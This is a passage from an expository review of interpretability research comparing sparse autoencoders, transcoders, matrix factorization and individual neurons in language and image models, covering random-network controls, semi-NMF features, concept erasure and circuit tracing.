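A unit's score is the visual similarity of the five images that activated it most, calculated with a measure based on another neural network. Scores closer to zero are better. K-means averaged −0.0159 and the best sparse autoencoder −0.0188. K-means also beat PCA, ICA and NMF. The autoencoder still did better than single neurons, so these results support learned directions in general but not the autoencoder in particular.

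This test checked whether the images that activate a unit most strongly look alike. That gave K-means an advantage, because it groups images with similar activations, and in an early layer such images tend to look alike. But K-means puts each image in only one cluster, so it would need a separate cluster for every common combination of features. The test doesn't measure this limitation, even though the purpose of a dictionary is to break an input into parts.

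The similarity score is also only a rough substitute for human judgement. Klindt and colleagues compared it with the choices people made in an earlier study of neurons. Agreement reached at most 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score worked best in the early layers, so they confined their main analysis to one of them.

### Features and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

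The results above come from small language models and image networks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. The team trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested whether the autoencoder was merely rediscovering neurons, since a direction in the residual stream could carry the output of a single neuron from an earlier MLP layer. For a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, it calculated each feature's correlation with every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. Inspection of some features alongside their best-matching neurons showed that the two had almost nothing in common.

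Templeton and colleagues then inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons. The neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts and seemed much harder to interpret. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, described 100 of each and predicted their activations on new text, and its predictions were significantly better for the features. It also rated how closely the text that activated each unit matched the unit's description, and the features scored higher than neurons in the preceding layer.

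This extends Bricken and colleagues' result to a far more capable model, but it compares features from the residual stream with neurons from an MLP layer. A feature in the residual stream can combine the outputs of many earlier layers, while a neuron makes one contribution to the stream. Some of the difference in interpretability might therefore come from where the units were found, not from whether they were learned directions or neurons. Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem by training an autoencoder on one MLP layer and comparing its features with the same layer's neurons.

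### Interpretable features in random networks

All these scores depend on the text or images as well as on the network. A direction might be easy to describe because the data have a simple structure that any network would preserve. Researchers can test this by repeating the analysis on an untrained network.

Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their model, which kept the distribution of the weights but destroyed whatever the model had learned. A sparse autoencoder trained on the shuffled model found many features that responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code. Apart from the single-token features, the researchers couldn't find explanations that made much sense. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure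 than the tokens alone would provide, but they based this on inspecting the features rather than scoring them.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a larger version of this control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of the following models:

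- the ordinary trained model
- the same model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread
- a version that kept the trained token embeddings but had random weights everywhere else
- the model as it was before any training
- a control in which each token received a new random vector every time it appeared

A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. The researchers then marked tokens in new passages, and the language model used each description to judge whether the feature was active on them. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. But the random versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained ones, which may help explain why Bricken and colleagues saw such a clear difference in their one-layer model.

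Random networks can score well because they preserve information about the input. Any given word is rare, so a list of which words are present is already sparse. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions for individual tokens and z contains mostly zeros. A random matrix W turns it into Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves the strengths z the same. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction for each common token even though the network has computed nothing useful. This argument covers only linear layers, but small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that nonlinear layers also preserve the sparse structure or even strengthen it. In the control, a token has no consistent vector, so the autoencoder has no such structure to find.

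The descriptions can make these features seem more sophisticated than they are. In one random network, a feature's top examples were all the word "tasks", but the language model described it as responding to nouns for "tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished". Another feature's strongest examples included Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but its description referred to individuals or entities with authority over something. A reader who saw only the descriptions might conclude that the network had learned about duties and authority, when the features responded only to a word and a string of letters.

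Heap and colleagues distinguished the networks by measuring how many different tokens activate each feature. If pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, across its strongest examples, the measure is the entropy

−Σₜ pₜ ln pₜ

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens is zero if the feature responds to only one token, and ln 8 ≈ 2.1 if its activation is evenly spread over eight. Average entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in random networks. Only the trained networks had features that responded to a wide range of tokens and were still easy to describe.

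These results agree with what Bricken and colleagues saw in their shuffled model. Training produces a different kind of feature, but the difference may not show up in an average interpretability score, because a feature for one word can score as well as a feature for an abstract idea. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in a trained network than in a random one.

Results from random networks don't change the finding that neurons in trained networks score lower than learned features on the same kind of test. But they suggest that some learned features may score well because they respond to only one token, which would be a less impressive reason for the gap. Klindt and colleagues similarly found that, with images, clusters were clearer than neurons even before the network was trained. To find out how much of the advantage comes from training, researchers would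 need to measure the gap between features and neurons in both trained and random networks.

### Random directions in a trained network

Researchers can also keep the trained network and restrict what the autoencoder can learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another they fixed the encoder's weights, apart from the thresholds, so that chance largely determined which inputs activated each unit. In a third they let the directions change during training, but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

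On Gemma 2 2B, the restricted autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on the usual tests:

| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction explains | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding single units that match known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

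Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't show that an autoencoder has learned a meaningful set of features. A score of 0.90 doesn't prove that a dictionary is right, since a heavily restricted one can score 0.87.

However, the version with adjustable directions is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as 0.8r + 0.6v, where r is the random start and v is any direction at right angles to it. Training can choose v, so it can give the unit a similarity of up to 0.6 with a meaningful direction. This is far more than chance would give, since two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The encoder can also learn which inputs activate the unit. Good results from this version show that many slightly different dictionaries score about equally well, but not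 that learning was unnecessary. Fixing the decoder or encoder completely is a stricter test, though the other half of the autoencoder can still learn.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. They used 3,200 random directions as the features, combined about 20 at a time to generate vectors of 100 numbers, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 units. When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67% of the variation but learned only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders also failed. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them.

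When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them. These data had no groups of related features and no words or images to interpret, so we can't tell from this experiment how understandable the wrong directions would be in a real model.

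### What a high score establishes

A high interpretability score means that a short description predicts when a unit is active. If the test covers weak activations as well as strong ones, comparing scores can show that one set of units is easier to describe than another. A high score can't show that the network computed the property described, since even a random network may pass a property on from its input. It also can't show that a direction is the only right one, since a nearby direction may score about as well.

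Testing a feature on specially chosen inputs can rule out simpler explanations of what it responds to. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded when a Python program misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". A feature for that string of letters would do the same, but this one did not respond to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to similar mistakes in two other programming languages and to errors without any misspelling, such as dividing by zero, so no single token could account for its responses.

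They also tested the feature's effect by changing its strength. When they set it to three times its highest normal strength, the model reported an error in a program that had none. When they set it to a large negative value, the model ignored a real bug and gave the output that the corrected program would have produced. These effects match the description "errors in code" much more closely than "misspelled words". But the researchers picked this feature by hand and used values far outside its normal range, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model relies on the feature when reading ordinary code.

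## Can matrix factorization compete with sparse autoencoders in language models?

Ordinary non-negative matrix factorization can't be used on most language models because some of their activations are negative. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 have gated MLP layers, which can produce negative activations. GPT-2's MLP layers aren't gated, but their activation function, GELU, turns many negative inputs into slightly negative outputs instead of zero.

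There are crude ways to remove the negative numbers. Replacing them with zero loses information, since −3 and −0.1 both become zero. Adding a constant to every activation makes an inactive neuron look active. Splitting each neuron into a positive and a negative half keeps all the information, but it doubles the size of the table and treats the halves as unrelated. Most researchers have changed the method instead of the data.

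### Dropping half of the constraint

Semi-NMF, which Ding, Li and Jordan introduced in 2010, still requires the strengths to be non-negative but lets the directions contain negative values. A group can therefore include neurons whose activations become more negative when the group's feature is present.

The earlier picture of a dog and grass shows what this freedom costs. Ordinary NMF had only one exact answer, the groups (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Semi-NMF would also accept (2, 1, −3) and (0, 0, 3). Position 1, which contains only the dog, becomes

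(4, 2, 0) = 2 × (2, 1, −3) + 2 × (0, 0, 3)

These groups also reconstruct the other three positions exactly, without any negative strengths. But the grass group is now active where there is no grass, only to cancel the negative weight in the other group. A preference for sparsity can rule this answer out, because the original groups have three nonzero weights instead of four and describe position 1 with one active group instead of two.

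Semi-NMF with an added sparsity preference is very close to a sparse autoencoder. Both require non-negative strengths and allow signed directions. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) applied semi-NMF to a model that generates text about images, and added a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The resulting loss has the same two terms as the one Bricken and colleagues used. The main difference is that a sparse autoencoder computes the strengths with an encoder, while semi-NMF searches for the best strengths for each input.

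Researchers applied this kind of factorization to language models two years before Bricken and colleagues' autoencoders. Barez and colleagues describe 2021 work in which Yun and colleagues factorized the hidden states of BERT, an early transformer from Google, into signed directions with non-negative strengths. Yun and colleagues used the results mainly for linguistic analysis.

### Neuron groups from 200 sentences

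Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-NMF to the neurons inside MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. They write the factorization as

A ≈ ZY

The letters have different roles here than in the earlier description of NMF. A has one row per neuron and one column per token. Each column of Z is a direction, and the matching row of Y gives that direction's strength on each token.

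For the data, they picked 20 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues sparse autoencoder features, and had the language model GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each. They then fitted between 100 and 400 directions per layer.

1. Run the sentences through the model and record the neurons' activations on every token.
2. Fill Z and Y with random numbers, with none below zero in Y.
3. Hold Y fixed and find the best Z.
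4. In each column of Z, keep the 1% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
5. Hold Z fixed and improve Y.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the result settles, which took about 3,300 rounds on average in Llama.

Step 3 is easy because Z has no sign constraint. It is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

Z = AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. Step 5 adapts Lee and Seung's multiplication rule to signed data:

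Y ← Y × √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

Here [ ]₊ keeps the positive entries of a matrix, [ ]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones, and both put zeros elsewhere. Suppose there is one direction, (2, −1), and one token with activations (4, −2), so the correct strength is 2. Then ZᵀA is 10 and ZᵀZ is 5. Starting from a guess of 1, the updates give 1.41, 1.68 and 1.83, and continue towards 2. For a token with activations (−4, 2), ZᵀA is −10, so the numerator is zero and the first update sets the strength to zero.

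Step 4 makes each feature a small group of neurons. An MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, and a group contains at most 143 of them, or 1%. For GPT-2, which has smaller layers, the researchers kept 5%. A sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active on a token, but not how many neurons each feature uses. The smaller groups also worked better. In one Llama layer, the steering score described below fell from 0.45 to 0.34 when groups could include 10% of the neurons.

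Each row of Y shows which tokens a group is active on. One group in Llama was active on forms of the word "resonate", and another on verbs for putting rules into effect, such as "enacted", "establishing" and "implement". Shafran and colleagues regard having this list of tokens as a fundamental advantage over sparse autoencoders, but the advantage is smaller than that suggests, because anyone can run text through an encoder and list the tokens that activate a unit. Y adds a complete record of the data that shaped the group, which is practical only because the dataset is so small.

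### Detecting and steering

The first test checked whether a direction responds to the concept it seems to represent. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from its strongest examples. Shafran and colleagues then generated five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. They took the highest cosine similarity between the direction and any token's activations in each sentence, averaged these within each set, and calculated

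score = log(average for fitting sentences / average for neutral sentences)

A score of zero means that the direction matches both sets equally. With natural logarithms, 0.69 means that it matches the fitting sentences twice as well as the other set. More than three quarters of the semi-NMF features scored above zero. In Llama, with 100 directions, the average score fell from 2.99 in the first layer to 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last.

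They made the same measurement on two sets of sparse autoencoders. The first was a set of public autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the outputs of MLP layers. They sampled 100 random features per layer from these. They trained the second set themselves on the same 200 sentences, with as many directions as semi-NMF. Semi-NMF generally matched or beat the public autoencoders, and it beat the ones trained on the same sentences.

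The second test was steering. The researchers gave Llama and Gemma the opening words "I think that" and amplified one feature while the model continued the sentence. To make features comparable, they adjusted the amplification until the model's predictions had shifted by a set KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They tried seven amounts, adding and subtracting the feature's direction, with eight continuations each. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept and on how fluent it was. Each feature's score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at its best setting, so text that expressed the concept but wasn't fluent would score poorly.

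Semi-NMF beat both sets of autoencoders in every layer tested. It also often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that had the advantage of being given the concept in advance. Difference-in-means averages the model's activations over 72 sentences about the concept and over 72 neutral ones, then uses the difference between the two averages as the direction.

Semi-NMF scored higher than the other methods, but no method scored well. In Llama, its average score ranged from 0.10 to 0.45 out of 2, depending on the layer. The standard deviation in the best layer was 0.32, so many semi-NMF features hardly steered the model.

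### A shared core for the days of the week

Shafran and colleagues also factorized a set of sentences about units of time and compared the neurons with the largest weights in each group to see how the groups overlap. The groups for the seven days shared many neurons with each other and few with randomly chosen groups. The groups for Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the groups for the working days.

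They then tested the overlap by intervening in GPT-2 Large. They amplified the neurons common to all seven days, and separately the neurons that belonged to only one day. For each, they measured the change in the model's logits for the names of the days. (A logit is the score that a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities.)

| Neurons amplified | Change for the matching day | Change for the other days |
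|---|---|---|
| Shared by all days | +4.7 to +6.0 | (all seven match) |
| Only Tuesday's | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Only Thursday's | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Only Sunday's | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

A rise of 5.8 makes a token about 330 times as likely relative to tokens whose logits haven't changed, so the shared neurons have a large effect. The neurons exclusive to one day mostly favour that day over the rest. The model seems to represent "Thursday" as a part shared by weekdays plus a part specific to Thursday.

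A neuron in the shared core takes part in seven features, but they are closely related, so it might be better to describe it as a neuron for days of the week than as one with seven separate meanings. Shafran and colleagues also suggest that feature splitting, in which a larger sparse autoencoder replaces one general feature with several specific ones, may reflect how the model combines neurons and not just how autoencoders train. The weekday experiment fits this idea, but it is one example, on sentences that the researchers chose for the purpose. It also measured effects only on the names of days, so the shared neurons might promote other words about time just as strongly.

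### How fair was the comparison?

The autoencoders trained on the same sentences were a weak baseline, even though Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of them with different settings and chose from 2,520 saved versions. They report that a weak sparsity setting made units respond to too many things, a strong one left many units dead, and the small dataset made training unstable. For Gemma, they ignored sparsity when choosing the best version, because considering it led them to select autoencoders with many dead units.

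Two hundred sentences probably contain a few thousand tokens, whereas Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors. Sparse autoencoders are also used mainly to find more features than there are neurons, but the dictionary here had only 100 directions for a layer with thousands of neurons. The comparison therefore shows that semi-NMF works better with very little data, but it provides little evidence about how the two methods would compare with plenty of data.

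The public autoencoders had plenty of data, but the comparison with them was uneven in other ways. Their 100 features were sampled at random from large dictionaries meant to cover all kinds of text, while the semi-NMF features came from sentences about 20 concepts that already had clear names. The detection test also used text that a language model had written to illustrate a concept, much like the text semi-NMF had learned from. The descriptions of the public features came from Neuronpedia, while the researchers generated the semi-NMF descriptions themselves, so differences in description quality may explain some of the gap in detection scores.

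Another problem is that the detection test compares activations with a feature's direction but doesn't use the encoder, whose separate weights and thresholds help keep a unit inactive on unrelated text.

These objections apply less to steering, which uses only the directions. The semi-NMF result is stronger evidence there, especially because semi-NMF also did well against difference-in-means. But neither test measures how much of the layer the groups account for. A dictionary could contain 100 groups that steer well and still miss most of what the layer does.

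### A strength for every token

Semi-NMF is hard to scale up because Y contains a strength for every direction on every token. With a hundred directions and a few thousand tokens, Y has a few hundred thousand entries. With the 4,096 directions of Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary and their 8 billion vectors, it would have about 33 trillion entries. At four bytes each, these would take up about 130 terabytes, and every round of fitting would have to update them all.

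A sparse autoencoder avoids this because its encoder can recompute the strengths whenever they are needed. During training, it processes a batch of vectors, adjusts its weights and discards the strengths. The memory it uses depends on the size of the dictionary and the batch, not on the total amount of data.

The memory problem can be avoided. The formula for Z uses Y only through AYᵀ and YYᵀ, which are both sums over tokens. A program could process the data in batches, add each batch's contribution to the two sums, and discard that part of Y. But it would have to find the strengths again on the next pass, and even after fitting, each new input requires another search for its strengths.

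Shafran and colleagues used at most 400 directions. They point to existing research on scaling up NMF and suggest replacing the multiplication rule with a form of gradient descent, but leave both for later work. More directions generally improved their detection scores, but scores fell in one Gemma layer, perhaps because there were fewer than 400 meaningful concepts to find in that layer for those sentences. Barez and colleagues note that large-scale comparisons with sparse autoencoders are still scarce.

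### A larger dictionary, on images

The best evidence about larger dictionaries comes from an image model. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) used semi-NMF as a baseline for its own method, which splits each coordinate of a layer's output into several sub-units. The method divides up the weights that feed the coordinate, so the sub-units always add up to the original value.

They tested the methods on the last layer of DINOv2, a transformer that processes each image as a sequence of small patches, also called tokens. The layer's output has 768 dimensions, and semi-NMF learned 6,144 directions, far more than in Shafran and colleagues' experiments. Memory limited semi-NMF to 400,000 tokens, less than a sixth of the full training sample, which had two tokens from each of about 1.3 million images.

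Three AI models compared the interpretability of units from two methods by choosing which unit's nine most strongly activating images formed the more coherent set. A second measure, the C-Score, calculates how similar a unit's top 100 images are. A third, SIM@1, measures how well a single concept describing the unit predicts its activation on all the test images. The last column shows how much of the variation in the original activations each method reproduces.

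| Units | Comparisons won | C-Score | SIM@1 | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 43% | 36.2 | 10.5 | 100% |
| Semi-NMF | 78% | 51.2 | 25.7 | 57% |
| TopK autoencoder | 47% | 47.6 | 26.7 | 89% |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 53% | 50.6 | 30.0 | 89% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 49% | 52.1 | 30.2 | 89% |
| DUNE | 67% | 64.9 | 34.1 | 100% |

Semi-NMF won more comparisons than any other method, including DUNE, but its lead depends on judging units only by their strongest examples. It was about level with the autoencoders on the C-Score and behind all three on SIM@1, which also covers weak activations. On another measure in the same study, based on each unit's top 30 images and a separate image model, semi-NMF units scored as less coherent than the original coordinates. Semi-NMF also lost its lead in direct comparisons on a second image transformer, where it won 47%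 of them and the three autoencoders won between 53% and 55%.

The 57% in the last column is a more serious weakness. When Bağcı and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the semi-NMF reconstructions, the model's image classification accuracy fell from 84.3% to 78.3%. With the TopK autoencoder it fell only to 82.2%. Semi-NMF had less data, and the gap might narrow if more memory allowed it to use more. But 6,144 directions are more than enough to reconstruct 768-dimensional activations exactly, and the fitted dictionary fell far short of that.

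Using the dictionary on new images would also be slow. Bağcı and colleagues timed only the last step, which rebuilds the activations from known strengths, and they warn that this understates the total time because it leaves out the search for those strengths. In language models, they compared DUNE with sparse autoencoders and transcoders but not with semi-NMF.

### Erasing a concept

Some tasks don't need a dictionary that covers all of a model's features. To erase one topic from a language model, researchers only need the directions related to it, and a few hundred sentences may be enough to find them. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) tested this in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 18 topics including Harry Potter and the Second World War. They used semi-NMF to find features in the MLP activations, then edited the MLP weights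 to remove the directions related to each topic.

They compared this with CRISP, which identifies a topic's features with a sparse autoencoder and then retrains the model to suppress them. The test used four-option multiple-choice questions, so a model that had completely forgotten the topic would be right 25% of the time. The model should still do well on similar topics, such as other fantasy novels.

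| Method | Gemma: erased topic | Gemma: similar topics | Llama: erased topic | Llama: similar topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | 43.7% | 69.9% | 43.8% | 75.1% |
| CRISP | 32.9% | 70.9% | 36.9% | 76.6% |
| Semi-NMF with EMBER | 37.7% | 77.8% | 29.1% | 76.4% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 29.2% | 82.0% | 26.9% | 79.2% |

CRISP removed more of the topic and did slightly less damage to similar ones. There was more of a trade-off when the models had to write their own answers. Llama's accuracy on the erased topic was 10.7% after semi-NMF and 4.8% after CRISP, but semi-NMF preserved more knowledge of similar topics (53.2% compared with 43.4%).

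EMBER, which Suslik and colleagues introduce, also edits the model's token embeddings. It factorizes the embeddings of the words in 300 sentences about the topic and 300 neutral ones. It then finds the directions that the topic's words share, such as those common to "Harry" and "Hogwarts", and subtracts them from those words' embeddings. This changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary. EMBER's factorization is sparse but allows negative strengths, so it isn't semi-NMF.

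Combining the two factorizations made the erasure much harder to undo. After the researchers retrained Llama on a few paragraphs about the erased topic, its accuracy recovered to only 35%, compared with 70–76% for earlier methods without EMBER. Much of that improvement comes from editing the embeddings, since adding EMBER to CRISP and another earlier method also reduced their relearned accuracy on Llama by 31–33%. CRISP retrains the model, while the semi-NMF method only removes directions from its weights, so CRISP's lead in the first two rows of the table doesn't show that autoencoder features are better units for erasure.

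## Are neurons good enough for tracing how a model computes?

To explain how a model reaches an answer, researchers need to know what each of its units represents and which units work together. A circuit is a small set of units and the connections between them that are responsible for a model's behaviour on a particular task. Researchers who traced circuits in fine detail mostly built them from learned features, because they expected circuits of single neurons to be too large to be useful.

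Two scores measure how good a circuit is. Suppose the task is to continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". The model's preference is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Researchers ablate units by fixing each unit's activation at its average over a dataset, then measure the preference again.

- Faithfulness is the share of the preference that survives when they ablate everything outside the circuit. A perfect circuit scores 1.
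- Completeness is the share that survives when they ablate only the circuit. A perfect circuit scores 0, because the rest of the model can't do the task without it.

Both scores subtract the preference that remains when every unit is ablated. If the preference is 4.5 in the full model and 0.5 with everything ablated, a circuit that gives 4.1 on its own has a faithfulness of (4.1 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 0.9, completeness is (0.9 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.1. A circuit can do well on faithfulness and badly on completeness if units outside it can do the same computation.

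### Two hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues used these scores to compare neurons with sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B. Their sentences came from four templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with the first noun.

The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so ablating them one by one would take too long. Integrated gradients, a standard shortcut, estimates each neuron's effect instead. It moves the neuron's activation in small steps from its value on "The secretary near the cars" to its value on the original sentence. At each step it measures how sensitive the model's preference is to the activation, then it multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change in activation to get a score. Each neuron at each token counts as a separate unit, and the circuit consists of the units with the highest scores.

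Arora and colleagues got circuits about 100 times smaller when they read neurons in their privileged basis, before the projection back down to the residual stream, instead of in the MLP layer's output. The projection spreads each neuron's contribution over thousands of output coordinates, so one important neuron can become many slightly important coordinates.

Circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. Replacing integrated gradients with a method called RelP closed the remaining gap. RelP treats the model as linear around one particular input by freezing the attention pattern, the rescaling factors and the nonlinear part of each MLP layer. It then scores every neuron in a single backward pass, whereas integrated gradients took ten.

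Gated MLP layers need one correction because they multiply two numbers together. If the numbers are 2 and 3, multiplying each by its own gradient credits each with 6, for a total of 12, although their product is 6. RelP halves each credit so that the total is 6.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching features from public autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. The researchers used the linear approximation only to choose the neurons, then tested the circuits in the original model. Results on two Gemma 2 models were similar.

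Two hundred neurons is a short list, but there are many connections between them. When Arora and colleagues pruned connections among the top thousand neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 to get above 80% faithfulness.

The tasks are also very narrow, with four templates and 40 test pairs for each. Narrow tasks can hide polysemanticity, because their sentences may contain only one of the things a neuron responds to. The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean would seem to respond only to citations if the test contained nothing else. So the result is good evidence that researchers can use neurons to locate a computation, but much weaker evidence that neurons separate a model's concepts across ordinary text.

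### From Dallas to Austin

A second experiment used 50 questions that require a chain of reasoning. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a model can first infer that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, Austin. Arora and colleagues looked for these steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Lindsey and colleagues had traced them in a different model in 2025, using learned features.

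For the Dallas question, RelP picked out 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 of them by hand because their automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted these into six groups. One group represented Dallas, another represented Texas, and a third seemed to make the model name a capital. The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state.

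Changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of the 50 questions.

This shows that small groups of neurons can carry separate steps of a computation. It is weaker evidence that the circuit is readable, because the researchers set aside more than 90% of the neurons RelP found. Even some of the neurons they kept fit their groups loosely. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and a neuron that helps the model say "Austin" is described as "words ending in 'un'".

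### Reading a unit from its weights

A list of texts that activate a neuron shows when it is active. The neuron's weights show what it looks for and what it does in response. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, use a 2021 proposal by Geva and colleagues to read an MLP layer as a kind of memory. Each neuron has a key, which is its row of the first weight matrix, and a value, which is its column of the second. The layer compares its input with every key and outputs

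b₂ + Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is its value. Since vᵢ is a direction in the residual stream, researchers can calculate which tokens it makes more likely. For example, a neuron in layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B is most active on words such as "apology" and "apologies", and its value promotes "apologize", "apology" and "apologies". The two kinds of evidence agree.

Transcoders have the same form. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Each of its units has an encoder row, which works like a key, and a decoder column, which works like a value. It has many more units than the layer has neurons, and only a few are active on any token. Transcoders are popular for tracing circuits because they describe how a layer gets from its input to its output, whereas sparse autoencoders describe the activations a layer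 has produced. This also lets researchers compare a transcoder feature weight by weight with a neuron.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, did this for models with gated MLP layers, where the key is slightly more complicated. A gated neuron's activation is σ(g) × u, where g and u are weighted sums of the input h:

g = w_g · h

u = w_u · h

When g is large, σ(g) is close to g, so the activation is roughly g × u. Suppose w_g is (1, 0) and w_u is (0, 1). The input (3, 3) gives an activation of about 9, and the input (3, −3) gives about −9. The neuron thus detects two directions, roughly w_g + w_u with a large positive activation and roughly w_g − w_u with a large negative one.

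Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign. This removes some polysemanticity without a learned dictionary. For example, Arora and colleagues found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B whose activation is negative on plural subjects in English and positive on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese forms of the verb "to be able to".

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

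Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed that circuits built from transcoder features and circuits built from neurons often contained units with the same function. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder row and decoder column both have a high cosine similarity to those of a single neuron, with the cut-off usually set at 0.6 or 0.7. Neuron features form a distinct cluster in most of the 13 public transcoders they examined.

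The table gives figures for some of these transcoders at a layer two thirds of the way through the model, with a cut-off of 0.6.

| Model | Neuron features as a share of the dictionary | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 38.0% |

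Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but account for over half of the activations in most of these models, because they are active far more often than other features. The share depends on the cut-off and the layers. It ranges from 14% to 59% with a cut-off of 0.7, averaged over the later half of each model.

This explains an odd result of Ye and colleagues, who found that 66% of the features in a Gemma 2 2B transcoder had no neuron with a similar output direction. They counted every feature equally, however rarely it was active. Most features in a dictionary can lack a matching neuron even if the features that contribute most to the computation are copies of neurons.

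Neuron features also appear in computations that other researchers had already studied. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features matching these neurons in transcoders for the same layer. Removing these features' contributions cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing those of the other features that write to the same part of the residual stream had no strong effect.

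### Replacing a layer with its strongest neurons

If transcoders mostly rediscover neurons, researchers might do as well as transcoders do by keeping a layer's most active neurons and ignoring the rest. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried this, keeping 32 to 128 neurons per token. They measured how closely the result reproduced the layer's output and how closely the model's predictions matched the original model's.

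Without adjustment, the pruned neurons did badly on both. In Gemma 3 4B, they reproduced the layer's output worse than a constant would have. Adding one learned matrix per layer to correct the pruned output brought the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, although the reconstruction was still much worse. Each matrix has about 6.5 million weights, compared with 1.3 billion in a transcoder with 262,144 features.

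Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter for the model's behaviour. That may be right, but the comparison favoured the neurons, because the researchers trained the correction partly to match the model's predictions and didn't train the transcoders this way. A fairer test would fine-tune both. Transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope collection did better than pruned neurons on another measure, which estimates how much of the path from a model's input to its output runs through identified units instead of unexplained error.

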